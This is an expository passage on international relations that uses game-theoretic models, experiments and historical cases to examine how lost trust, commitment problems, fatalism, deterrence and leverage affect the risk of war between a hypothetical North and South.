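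Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust harmed by deception never fully recovers, but five rounds of good behaviour are weak evidence for such a strong claim. The long-run gap of 37 percentage points is an extrapolation with a standard error of 17 points, so the true gap could be quite small or nearly twice as large. The experiment also made recovery too easy in one respect, because participants learned what the partner would have returned even when they kept their money. A government that breaks off relations after a betrayal gets much less evidence that its neighbour has reformed.

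Not all lies damage trust. In experiments reported in *Prosocial Lies* (2014), people became more trusting after they were told, or saw someone else told, a lie that benefited the listener. A lie's effect on trust seems to depend on what it reveals about the liar's preferences.

The same idea may explain why an apology can backfire. In one study that Schweitzer and colleagues describe, people watched a job candidate respond to being accused of filing an incorrect tax return. If the accusation was that she had made a mistake, they trusted her more when she apologised, but if it was that she had been dishonest, they trusted her more when she denied it. Apologising for dishonesty admits to bad intentions rather than incompetence. *Repairing trust with individuals* reports the same pattern for groups, which judged more harshly than individuals did unless the response suited the offence. North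 may therefore be tempted to deny that the cabinet ordered the seizure. If South later finds the order, North will have added a lie to the original offence, and people in these experiments found lies hardest to forgive.

### Do other states take note?

Strangers in a laboratory know nothing about each other's past, but a state that breaks its word may also lose the trust of governments it never wronged. That loss of trust would add to the cost of the seizure and might outlast South's anger.

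The record of alliances gives this some support. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) found that leaders who had honoured their alliance commitments were more likely to form new alliances than those who had broken them. *Reputation and Interstate Conflict* (Crescenzi, 2007) examined whether states learn from how a rival treats third parties, and found that a record of hostility toward others makes conflict with that rival more likely. Neither result proves that lost trust was the cause. A state that breaks its alliances may be in decline or turmoil, and so be a less useful ally regardless of its honesty.

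The best-known sceptics of reputation study *resolve*, or willingness to fight, and a state can be resolute without being trustworthy. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press examined crises such as those before the Second World War and over Berlin. He argued that leaders judge whether a threat is credible by the enemy's present power and interests, and pay little attention to whether it backed down before. The evidence is mixed even for resolve. In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges.

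Press's argument still has some force when applied to trust. If South's ministers judge North mostly by how many tanks it has now, both the seizure and any later restraint will matter less than the formulas suggest.

Mercer (1996), in *Reputation and International Politics*, argues that states cannot easily acquire the reputations they want, because people explain conduct they dislike by the other side's character and conduct they like by its circumstances. They see a rival that stands firm as aggressive, and one that gives way as having had no choice. He was writing about resolve, but the same habit would make trust in a rival very slow to recover. South would attribute the seizure to North's greed, and North's following years of restraint to the threat of South's bombers. By Bayes' rule, restraint that any neighbour would have shown under the same threat is no evidence of good intentions,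 so South's reading might even be correct.

### Mistrust across generations

In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, Nunn and Wantchekon (2011) combined records of slave exports with a survey of some 20,000 Africans. More than a century after the trade had ended, people from ethnic groups that had lost more members to slavers said they trusted their relatives, neighbours and local government less.

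A correlation like this could arise if groups that were already distrustful had sold more people into slavery. To address this, Nunn and Wantchekon used the distance of each group's homeland from the coast, which affected the group's exposure to the trade but which its members had not chosen. They still found lower trust among the more exposed groups. The method fails if living near the coast affects trust in some other way, for instance through later colonial rule, so they also checked regions that had no such slave trade and found no similar pattern. Most of the effect appears to come from beliefs and norms that people carry with them rather than from the institutions around them.

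*The Legacy of Historical Conflict* (Besley and Reynal-Querol, 2014) found that African countries with more recorded conflicts between 1400 and 1700 have had more conflict since independence, and that their people report less trust and weaker national identity. Causation is harder to establish here because fertile land or a contested trade route could have caused fighting in both periods, and the surviving records cover some regions far better than others.

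*Seeds of Distrust* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) provides a more direct test by comparing surveys of Ugandans taken before and after an outbreak of ethnic fighting between 2002 and 2005. Trust in other people fell more where the fighting was worse, and people there identified more strongly with their own ethnic group. The paper describes these effects as large.

All of this work measures what ordinary people think of those around them after enslavement or war, so we can't use it to estimate how long a cabinet will resent the loss of an oil terminal. It is more relevant if the seizure leads to war, since mistrust could then outlive everyone who took part in the decision. L in the earlier formula should include the harm from that lasting mistrust.

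### China and the United States, 1950–2000

Relations between governments can also recover well after a war. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950 until the armistice of 1953. The United States then kept up a trade embargo on China for almost two decades, and the two countries came close to fighting over Taiwan's offshore islands in 1954 and 1958. But President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972, the two countries opened full diplomatic relations in 1979, and in 2000 Congress voted to make China's normal trade terms permanent.

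It isn't clear how much of this was trust. Soviet and Chinese troops had clashed on their border in 1969, and by 1972 China and the United States each wanted help against the Soviet Union. Two governments can cooperate against a common enemy while distrusting each other's intentions. Trade later gave both sides reasons other than goodwill to keep the peace. The relationship survived the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the crisis over Taiwan in 1996 and the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which suggests that by then it could withstand serious shocks, though it doesn't show that either side had come to see the other as benign.

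The Chinese case means that South may cooperate again well before it trusts North, if South's interests change. That makes the expected cost of a seizure lower than it would be if South had to forgive North first. But North can't make a common enemy appear, and a late recovery reduces the loss only slightly. More than twenty-one years passed between China's entry into the Korean War and Nixon's visit. With δ at 0.9, North would lose 18 if South stopped cooperating for that long, compared with 20 if South never cooperated again.

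## What if one side believes that conflict is inevitable?

Rebuilding trust takes time, and a government that expects war may think it doesn't have enough. If South's cabinet is convinced that it will eventually have to fight North, it has little reason to answer North's gestures or wait for better ones. But war is wasteful, so it is not obvious why any war should be inevitable. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two governments that know how destructive a war will be don't agree on a settlement beforehand.

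### Why there is nearly always a deal

Fearon imagines two parties dividing $100. Either can start a war, in which each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each of them, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, state A would win a war against state B with probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB respectively. War is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. If A's share in a peaceful settlement is x, A prefers the settlement when x is above p − cA, and B prefers it when x is below p + cB. The shares between these two limits form the *bargaining range*. Its width is cA + cB, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

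This result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that the sides can divide the prize. Some prizes look indivisible. A dispute over which prince should take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and Fearon remarks that doubtless nobody thought of letting the candidates take turns. But states can usually compensate each other in other ways, and Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that two states could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and none of the destruction, but they don't because the loser might fight anyway.

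So a war is inevitable only if something prevents the two sides from reaching or keeping a deal. Fearon concludes that the two main obstacles are private information and commitment problems.

Private information can prevent a deal because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, neither will accept less than $80, and no split can satisfy them. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In 1903, Japan's leaders knew far more about Russia's forces in north-east Asia than Russia knew about Japan's. Before going to war in 1904, they repeatedly offered a compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government refused because it thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan couldn't persuade the Russians by praising its own army,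 and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

More trust, in Kydd's sense, might not have prevented that war. The Russians misjudged what Japan could do, and believing that Japan would return cooperation would not have corrected the mistake. Trust matters much more for commitment problems.

### Promises that a change in power can undo

Suppose a state is strong now but expects its rival to overtake it. The rival wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it offers generous terms for years to come. Once it is strong, it will have a reason to break the agreement, and no court can stop it. The declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win. Such a *preventive war* results from a *commitment problem*, in which one side will later have a reason to break a deal that both would accept if they could be sure of it. Fearon quotes the historian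 A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

Powell works out how large the shift in power has to be. In one version of his model, a war destroys a share d of everything in dispute, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both sides are very patient, the declining state attacks when

Δ > d / (1 − d)

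If a war would destroy 10 per cent of the prize, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points is enough to cause it. If it would destroy 30 per cent, the shift must exceed 43 points. If it would destroy half, no shift is large enough. A very destructive war is therefore easier to avoid, even between rivals who don't trust each other at all.

The same condition covers disputes over sources of strength, such as the Golan Heights. A state that gives up high ground to keep the peace will be weaker when its rival makes the next demand. In Powell's model, small concessions need not lead to war, but a concession that greatly changes each side's chance of winning can.

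### How trust can keep the peace

In this example, which uses invented numbers, South is strong now and North is rising. They are disputing a prize worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. A war would do 0.05 worth of damage to each side, and the winner would keep the prize from then on. South would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.5 tomorrow.

If South attacks today, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.05 = 1.55. If it keeps the peace, North can give it at most all of today's prize, worth 1. Tomorrow North will set the terms and will only need to offer South what it could get by fighting then, which is 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45. Peace is worth at most 1.45 to South, so South attacks.

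Yet both sides would prefer some peaceful deals. North can expect only 0.2 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.35 from the war, so it would be better off with any deal that gave South less than 1.65 in total. Suppose North hands over today's prize and promises South 0.6 tomorrow. If South believes the promise with probability r, peace is worth

1 + 0.6r + 0.45(1 − r)

which is at least 1.55 when r is two thirds or more. The more power South expects to lose, the more it has to trust North.

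| South's chance of winning tomorrow | What South gets tomorrow if North breaks its promise | Trust South needs to accept the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | none |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 89% |

In Fearon's own model, everyone knows that a state will take whatever its power allows. Trust is zero, so no hostile act can reduce it. The example here differs because North may be benign, in which case it will keep its promise even when it could safely break it.

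That possibility can decide whether there is a war. In the terminal example, South's trust in North was 60 per cent before the seizure and 27 per cent afterwards. If South's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, North can keep the peace at 60 per cent trust by promising South 0.62 tomorrow, which leaves North with 0.38. After the seizure, North would have to promise 0.82, leaving itself 0.18, about half of what it could expect from the war. North would not want to keep any promise large enough to satisfy South, so the seizure has made a previously avoidable war inevitable.

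Patience makes peace harder to keep here, whereas it made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. South would fight to secure a share of future prizes, but North can only guarantee a payment from today's prize. If the discount factor is below about 0.71, South would keep the peace without trusting North at all, but if it is higher, South needs some trust.

### Shifting power in the laboratory

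*The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) predicts that a longer expected relationship makes these commitment problems worse. In the paper's experiment, players did fight more preventive wars when they had more reason to care about later rounds.

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) tested other parts of the theory on 470 students in Nanjing. In each round, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and then a share of another 10. The declining player could accept each offer or fight for all 20. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player's chance of winning fell from 80 per cent in the first stage to 30 per cent in the second.

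An immediate attack was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, while the rising player could hand over at most 10 in the first stage. Declining players who wanted only to maximise their average earnings and expected nothing in the second stage should always have attacked. The researchers then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the game | What should happen in theory | Games with an attack in the first stage |
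|---|---|---|
| Basic game | war | 57% |
| Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | peace | 41% |
| Rising player can make a binding promise | peace | 44% |
| Players can chat for two minutes first | war | 29% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | war | 37% |
| War costs each side 9 tokens | peace | 27% |
| War costs each side 1 token | war | 72% |

The differences are mostly in the direction Fearon and Powell would expect, but much smaller than in theory. Many declining players kept the peace when they should have attacked, perhaps because they preferred a safe 10 tokens to a gamble worth 11. Many others attacked when a deal was available. The cost of war made the largest difference. When it was high, attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds.

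Binding promises helped less than they should have, partly because rising players often promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases they promised fewer than the 11 tokens that an attack was worth. The declining player attacked 60 per cent of the time after these low promises and 32 per cent of the time after promises of at least 11.

In the basic game, the rising player could announce a second-stage offer but didn't have to honour it. These announcements didn't measurably change the attack rate, and declining players were right to ignore them, since the average second-stage offer was less than half a token.

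Chatting halved the attack rate, although the rising player was still just as free to cheat. Pairs who had chatted often agreed on five tokens in each stage, which required the declining player to wait for the second five. Declining players rejected 31 per cent of first offers of five after chatting, compared with 66 per cent in the basic game. This looks like trust, but Abbink and colleagues doubt that explanation because the formal announcements still had little effect on players who had chatted. The chat may instead have helped pairs settle on an equal split as the obvious outcome.

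Among players who kept the same partner, those who had fought in earlier rounds were more likely to fight again. The earlier attacks may have damaged relations, or some pairs may have contained more aggressive people.

### When leaders believe that war is coming

So far, we have assumed that both sides calculate the odds correctly, but leaders' perceptions can be wrong. *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (Levy, 1987) suggests that the temptation to attack early depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they think it will fall, how likely they think a later war is, and whether they believe they can win now with acceptable losses.

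Whether South should attack now can depend on how likely it thinks a later war is. Suppose any war would cost South 20, and losing would cost another 100. If South attacks now, it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so its expected cost is 40. If it has to fight later, its chance of winning falls to 50 per cent and its expected cost rises to 70. Waiting is better if South thinks the chance of a later war is below four in seven, or about 57 per cent.

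A cabinet that puts the chance of war at 40 per cent expects to lose 28 by waiting, so it waits. If its generals convince it that war is inevitable, the expected loss from waiting rises to 70, and it attacks. A war that was less likely than not becomes certain because one side believed it was inevitable. Levy notes that statesmen who call a war inevitable presumably mean only that it is very likely, but the cabinet in this example would attack even if it thought war was 60 per cent likely.

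*The Iron Dice* (Tierney, 2024) calls this kind of belief *fatalism*, the view that one has little or no power to direct events. It argues that a temporary military advantage rarely causes a war by itself. After Japan defeated Russia in 1905, Germany could have attacked France while Russia, France's main ally, was weak, but it stayed at peace. An advantage is far more dangerous when leaders also think they will have to fight eventually, because they then only have to decide when. They may also dismiss a rival's peace offers as stalling.

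### Germany before 1914

Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable and should come "the sooner the better", as Levy quotes him. In the spring of 1914 he wanted a preventive war while Germany could still win one. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the chancellor, thought at first that he could contain the crisis that followed the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand that June. By late July he felt that a fate beyond human power was hanging over Europe. In 1917 he said that the war had been, in a certain sense, preventive.

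The historian Wolfgang Mommsen concluded that the German belief in an inevitable war acted as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tierney agrees, and gives examples of how the belief distorted German judgement. Germany's leaders feared that France and Russia were rearming to destroy them, but ignored how much of this was a response to Germany's own rearmament. They also made little effort to divide their rivals by improving relations with one of them.

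Historians disagree about how much of this was fear. Some hold that Germany and Austria-Hungary were the main authors of the war, while others describe all the great powers as sleepwalkers who didn't see it coming. Fritz Fischer, the best-known historian of the first group, considered it an unprovoked war of aggression. By his definition, a war is preventive only if the other side really intended to attack within a few years. Levy objects that this definition makes it too easy to find Germany guilty, and that a motive depends on what the attacker believed. Germany's beliefs help explain why it fought, but whether it could have avoided war with Russia depends on what Russia would have done.

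Tierney thinks leaders become fatalistic partly to escape responsibility for a disaster they have helped to cause. If so, their fatalism may be a result of the choice for war as well as a cause of it, which makes it harder to use as an explanation. Bethmann had also not entirely given up on directing events, since he insisted that Russia mobilise first so that Britain and the German Social Democrats would blame Russia. But Moltke, at least, did not invent his belief in July as an excuse, because he had called war unavoidable years before the crisis.

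The advantage of striking first was not enough to cause the war either. Fearon points out that the great powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914, and that worries about attacking first became important only late in the crisis. He thinks this advantage made war more likely by narrowing the range of deals that each side could trust the other to keep.

Tierney finds a similar pattern in Japan in 1941. The navy's chief of staff argued that Japan could win now but was growing weaker while its enemy grew stronger. When a report showed that Japan's war production was a tenth of America's, the army accepted the findings and ordered every copy destroyed. On 6 December, Japanese diplomats in Washington cabled that the United States might still be open to a deal, and Tokyo ignored them. British leaders in 1914 and American leaders in 1941 were much less fatalistic,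 though they had less control over whether war began. Tierney examines only four governments in two wars and presents the cases as a first test of the theory.

### Bismarck's objection

Otto von Bismarck, who directed Prussian and then German policy from 1862 to 1890, also had generals who wanted to fight before it was too late. Moltke's uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, favoured attacking France in 1867 and Russia in 1887. Bismarck refused both times. He compared preventive war to suicide for fear of death, and argued that no statesman can foresee the future well enough to know that a war will come.

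Prussia and France did go to war in 1870, but Bismarck did much to bring that about. Germany and Russia stayed at peace for 27 years after 1887, and during that time Bismarck's successors let his treaty with Russia lapse. We can't tell whether keeping the treaty would have prevented the war of 1914. But the elder Moltke's forecast left out a generation of peace, which was worth having even if the war was inevitable.

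### How often do rising powers end up at war?

People who think a war between the United States and China is likely often cite the political scientist Graham Allison. In a 2017 book, he examined 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war. He called this danger the "Thucydides Trap". But Abbink and colleagues point out that Allison insists war between the United States and China is not inevitable.

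Sixteen cases are too few to give a precise rate of war. Even if Allison had drawn them at random, a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 93 per cent would fit the count reasonably well. He could not draw them at random, and historians pay more attention to rivalries that ended in war. If he missed a dozen peaceful transitions, including them would reduce the share that ended in war from 75 to 43 per cent.

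It can also be hard to say which state was rising. Allison's count includes the First World War as a case of a rising Germany challenging Britain, but the German leaders who wanted a preventive war feared Russia's rise, and in that rivalry Germany was the declining power. Allison's two cases since 1945 both ended without war. Powell's condition may explain the Cold War case, since nuclear weapons greatly increased what a war would destroy, but one case is weak evidence for a trend.

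Even a correct figure of 75 per cent would not tell a government how much its own conduct could change the odds.

### Judging whether a conflict is avoidable

A government should be suspicious of anyone who claims that a particular war is certain. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin came up heads. If both sides could foresee exactly when bargaining would fail, they could usually change their offers in time, so wars caused by private information tend to surprise them.

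South's ministers can more easily judge whether the conditions for a deal exist. They can ask whether North would accept some settlement if it were sure that South would keep it. They can compare the expected shift in power with the damage a war would do. They can also look at whether North arms when South arms and relaxes when South relaxes. If it does, South has some influence over the risk of war. German leaders before 1914 misread evidence of this kind about France and Russia.

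Offers can provide more evidence about whether the other side can be satisfied, but concessions may also make it stronger. In the 1930s, Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to find out whether anything would satisfy Hitler. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, a senior British official thought this might be only the first step in an eastward expansion, but warned against rushing to conclusions. By August 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way of accommodating Hitler. Powell uses the case to show that better information can make war more likely, because Britain fought once it was confident that no acceptable deal existed. By then, Britain had allowed Germany to take Czechoslovakia, which made Germany stronger.

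"Inevitable" can also mean that a war will happen eventually. In a model of arms spending, Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, find that if the losses from war are neither very small nor very large, war is certain to happen at some point, but peace can last for any length of time first. Trust can still be valuable in that case by delaying war. Suppose North would lose 100 in a war, and its annual discount factor is 0.9. If the chance of war is 2 per cent a year, the expected loss in today's terms is about 17. If a loss of trust permanently raises the chance to 5 per cent a year, the expected loss rises to about 34, although war is certain eventually in both cases.

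Leaders may think they can prevent a war that a rival has already decided on, as Britain did for much of the 1930s. Tierney connects this with a common *illusion of control*, and suspects that both the British in 1914 and the Americans in 1941 overestimated their power to keep the peace. Leaders may also make the opposite mistake and see a war as inevitable when they could have avoided it. The first mistake is obvious once the enemy attacks, but the second is much harder to detect, because a government that attacks for fear of a later war gets the war it predicted. The historical record therefore probably makes pessimists look wiser than they were.

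A government also has to consider what its rival believes. Tierney advises leaders to avoid provocations that would confirm a rival's belief that war is inevitable. In the earlier example, South would attack if it thought a later war was more than 57 per cent likely. If North's seizure of the terminal raises South's estimate from 50 to 60 per cent, South will attack at once, even if North had no plans to fight. If South's estimate is already 90 per cent, the seizure doesn't change its decision, but restraint alone is unlikely to prevent the attack either. North would have to lower South's estimate a great deal or reduce the shift in power that South fears.

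## When is a hostile act worth its cost although conflict is avoidable?

In the examples so far, seizing the terminal has made war more likely or left the odds unchanged. But when the chance of war isn't fixed, a hostile act can also lower it, and some hostile acts prevent wars. If the seizure cut the chance of war from 30 per cent to 20, North would gain 10.8 on the earlier figures, nearly as much as the 11.8 it loses when the chance rises from 20 per cent to 30. A hostile act has larger effects when conflict is avoidable, but they can be good or bad, so a rule against ever damaging trust while peace is possible would go too far.

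### When toughness works

Whether a hostile act raises or lowers the chance of war depends on what South does when it is afraid. Suppose South puts the chance that North will be aggressive at 30 per cent before the act and 60 per cent after it. With the assurance payoffs given earlier, South cooperates while it puts that chance below one half, so the act makes it defect. In the game of chicken, South stands firm only while it puts the chance below one third, so the same act makes it yield.

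In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal theories, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) explain that the effect of toughness depends on what causes aggression. In the assurance game, aggression comes from fear, so a show of toughness can lead to war, whereas in chicken it comes from a lack of fear, so toughness can make the other side back down.

They also show how one kind of dispute can produce either game. Two states each hold part of a territory, and each can try to grab more, for example by sending soldiers into a contested valley, though the attempt may fail. If only one side succeeds, the other must give way or fight. If both succeed, neither can retreat, and they go to war. The game resembles chicken if the extra land a state could extract is worth more to it than the military advantage of occupying the valley. If the military advantage is worth more, the game can become an assurance game, because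 each side needs to move in if it expects the other to.

In the chicken case, a more destructive war can be more likely. Suppose two equally strong states start with half the territory each, an attempted grab succeeds half the time, and occupying land brings no military advantage. The cost of an attempt varies evenly between zero and a fifth of the territory's value, and each state knows only its own. Baliga and Sjöström's formula then gives these results:

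| Cost of war to each side, as a share of the territory's value | Chance that a given side attempts a grab | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 1% |
| 20% | 40% | 4% |
| 40% | 67% | 11% |

Each side grabs more often because it expects the other to concede more to avoid a terrible war. Powell's model gave the opposite result, but in that model the danger came from a shift in power rather than from each side trying to exploit the other's caution.

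Britain and France played something like this game in the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s. Both built forts and sent expeditions to claim the valley, and according to a historian whom Baliga and Sjöström quote, neither government wanted to fight. Local commanders clashed anyway, and neither side could back down. So toughness is most likely to prevent a war if the other side sees it before committing itself.

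In the assurance case, very little real hostility can start a war. Suppose striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, and war costs each side 38 per cent of the value of what they are disputing. Being the attacker adds a further cost, which varies evenly across states from 0 to 39 per cent of that value. About one state in twenty is then a hawk, which would attack even a neighbour that was sure to stay peaceful. States that are almost hawks will attack too, because they face a 5 per cent risk of meeting a hawk. One state in ten will now attack, and that higher risk leads the next group to attack as well. After 27 steps every state attacks, although all of them, even the hawks, would prefer peace to a war in which both attack. Peace would be possible if there were no hawks, so in a rivalry like this one even a small loss of trust can be disastrous.

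### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis contrasted the spiral model with a *deterrence model*, in which one state wants to expand and takes restraint as a sign of weakness. People usually label the models "1914" and "Munich". They imply opposite policies on the same act, and a government that follows the wrong model makes war more likely.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky model deterrence with a rival that the earlier models left out, one that would exploit a peaceful neighbour but will hold back if it expects retaliation. Let South be this rival, and let it move first. North wants peace if South holds back, and would rather retaliate if South attacks. With invented numbers that fit their model, and North's payoff first, the game is:

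| | South holds back | South attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **North holds back** | 1, 1 | −1, 1.5 |
| **North retaliates** | 0.5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If North's response doesn't depend on what South does, South does better by attacking. But if North sees South's move clearly and copies it, South gets 1 by holding back and 0 by attacking, so it holds back. If North will never retaliate because it wants to protect good relations, South attacks and North gets −1.

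Deterrence becomes harder if North sometimes mistakes restraint for an attack. South can't always attack, because North would then always retaliate. But if South never attacked, North would dismiss every apparent attack as a mistake, and South could attack safely. In equilibrium, South attacks just often enough to make North indifferent between retaliating and not, which with these payoffs means an apparent attack has a one-in-three chance of being real. North retaliates just often enough to make South indifferent between attacking and holding back.

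| Chance that North misreads restraint | How often South attacks | How often North retaliates after an apparent attack | North's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 34% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 5% | 38% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 11% | 50% | 0.78 |
| 40% | 17% | 71% | 0.67 |

Even when North cannot reliably tell whether South has attacked, it does far better by sometimes retaliating than by never retaliating. But only a third of apparent attacks are real, so two thirds of North's retaliation hits South when South had held back.

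Retaliation need not damage trust if South attacked, since even a benign North would respond to an attack. But if South had not attacked, it would see North's response as an unprovoked strike. Better intelligence about South's actions therefore helps North protect both its border and its relations with South.

Misidentifying the attacker causes similar harm. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe a model with several possible attackers, which fits cyberattacks well. If North blames the wrong neighbour, the guilty one escapes punishment. North also becomes more hesitant to act on evidence against the innocent one, which can then attack more safely. In this respect, missing an attack does less harm than blaming the wrong state.

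All of this assumes that North would want to retaliate. During the Cold War, the hardest question was often whether a nuclear power would carry out a threat when doing so might destroy it. Schelling wrote that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt whether American troops would defend France.

North's ministers usually won't know whether South is frightened or opportunistic. Suppose the chance of war is 20 per cent, and a seizure would raise it to 30 per cent if South is frightened but lower it to 10 per cent if South is opportunistic. On the earlier figures, North loses 11.8 in the first case and gains 9.4 in the second. The ministers should therefore be at least 56 per cent sure that South is opportunistic before they act.

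### Small encroachments

An opportunistic rival may advance in steps too small to justify a war, a method Schelling called *salami tactics*. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that several experts see Chinese naval activity in the South China Sea this way.

A model by Wolitzky illustrates the problem. Suppose a settlement is worth 1 more in total than a fight, and South decides how much of that gain to claim. If North can see the claim exactly, South claims the whole gain and North accepts, since it would do no better by fighting. If North sees the claim only roughly, it has to fight sometimes, because if it always accepted, South would take so much that North would rather fight. Yet South still claims the whole gain, because North could hardly tell a claim of 0.99 from a claim of 1, so claiming slightly less would barely reduce the risk of war.

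When the two sides deal with each other repeatedly, North can draw a line and treat any apparent crossing as a reason for conflict. Wolitzky finds that such a *tripwire* can protect almost any division of the gain at little risk of war, but only under fairly demanding conditions. The strongest evidence of a large claim must be reliable, so that North rarely reacts by mistake. Both sides must also see the same evidence and care enough about the future. If only North sees the evidence, it will be tempted to let apparent violations pass, and in a large class of strategies it then gets none of the gain.

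Announcing a line in advance also makes a hostile response less damaging to trust. If South's patrols keep moving the border markers and North bombs an outpost without warning, South may think North was looking for an excuse. If North had said it would respond to any outpost across the river, a benign South could have avoided the bombing by staying on its own side.

### When pressure makes agreement more attractive

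Hostile acts can also provide *leverage*, the ability to make the other side's alternative to an agreement worse. Suppose South is diverting a shared river, and continuing is worth 6 more to it than stopping. North imposes sanctions that cost South 10. South gets −4 if it continues, 0 if it stops and North lifts the sanctions, and −10 if it stops and North keeps them. If r is South's estimate of the chance that stopping will end the sanctions, it should stop only if

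10r > 6

or when r is above 60 per cent. In general, the cost of the sanctions multiplied by r must exceed what South gives up by complying.

South's estimate will be low if it doesn't know exactly what North wants, expects North to answer one concession by demanding another, or doesn't believe that North will keep its word. Even severe sanctions give South no reason to comply if it expects them to continue anyway.

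Leverage therefore depends on the trust that hostile acts tend to destroy. Suppose South's estimate equals its trust in North. In the terminal example, that trust fell from 60 per cent to 27 per cent after the seizure, or to 7 per cent if the seizure broke a promise. To make South stop diverting the river, the sanctions would have to cost it 10 if its trust were 60 per cent, about 22 at 27 per cent and about 86 at 7 per cent. So a government that wants to use pressure has its own reason to keep its promises.

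The terminal would be poor leverage, because North profits by holding it and South may doubt that North would give it back. A trade embargo that also hurts North is more believably temporary. If North lifts it promptly when South complies, South may trust North more than before, since a hostile state would have been tempted to keep up the pressure.

Weapons can also give a state leverage in negotiations. The economists Garfinkel and Syropoulos summarise research in which arming for this purpose can prevent war in the short run. Over a longer period, peace may fail if the winner of a war today would have an advantage in any later one.

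### When a long future makes conflict worse

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a long future gave both sides a reason to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that it can also make them fight harder over the terms. In his model, two states first choose between two possible agreements, then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either could break the agreement. Each prefers a different agreement, and both lose something every day they hold out. If they care a great deal about the future, they are less tempted to break the agreement, but they also gain more from getting the one they prefer and are more willing to hold out for it.

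In one of Fearon's examples, the better agreement is worth 1 a year, the worse one is worth 0, and deadlock is worth −5. The average delay in the slowest equilibrium depends on how heavily the states discount the future.

| Yearly discount rate | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 1 year | 63% |
| 2% | 5 years | 18% |

More pressure shortens the wait but does not necessarily reduce the total loss from waiting. If each side lost 10 a year to deadlock instead of 5, the average delay would halve, so the total loss would stay about the same.

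Studies of actual negotiations give Fearon some support. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little evidence that fear of broken promises hampered the talks at the 1978 Bonn economic summit. Other studies Fearon cites found that governments often failed to agree because neither side would accept the other's terms. But Fearon points out that governments seldom negotiate seriously if they expect the other side to cheat, so a lack of trust may do most of its harm by preventing talks from starting. The prediction of longer delays is also less certain when states can propose many compromises, because in some models that allow this, they agree immediately.

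A long future can make open conflict more likely, as well as delay a settlement. Tingley says that Stergios Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos made a similar point in 1996. In *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) study rivals who cannot make binding agreements about arms, when a war would change their positions for a long time. In their model, open conflict becomes more likely as the future becomes more important, and participants in their laboratory experiment behaved as the model predicted.

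In a simple example, two rivals share an income of 10 a year equally, and each spends 2 on arms. Peace is therefore worth 3 a year to each, or 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's. A war would destroy six-tenths of this year's income. Each side has an even chance of winning, and the winner takes what remains this year, keeps the whole income in later years and needs no more arms. Each side's expected income this year is 2, which only covers its arms spending, so war is worth 5δ/(1 − δ). At a δ of 0.5, peace is worth 6 and war 5. At 0.9, peace is worth 30 and war 45. War is the better choice when δ is above 0.6.

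Unlike a betrayed state in the prisoner's dilemma, the loser here can't punish anyone later. If fighting for lasting gains is worthwhile, the value of the future relationship doesn't give either side a reason to hold back, because each hopes to take all the future gains for itself.

But lost trust can help create this situation. If each side spends an amount a on arms every year and nothing else changes, peace is better as long as δ is below 3/(3 + a).

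| Yearly arms spending by each side | Peace is better if δ is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 |

Two rivals with a δ of 0.9 would keep the peace if they each spent 0.2 on arms. If a hostile act frightened them into spending 1 each, both would do better by fighting.

Arms may also make war too destructive to be profitable. *The Costs of Conflict*, which builds on McBride and Skaperdas's work, argues that cooperation is more likely if the damage from war grows with the amount of weaponry. In the example where each side spends 2, peace would be better at any δ if war permanently ruined half the income.

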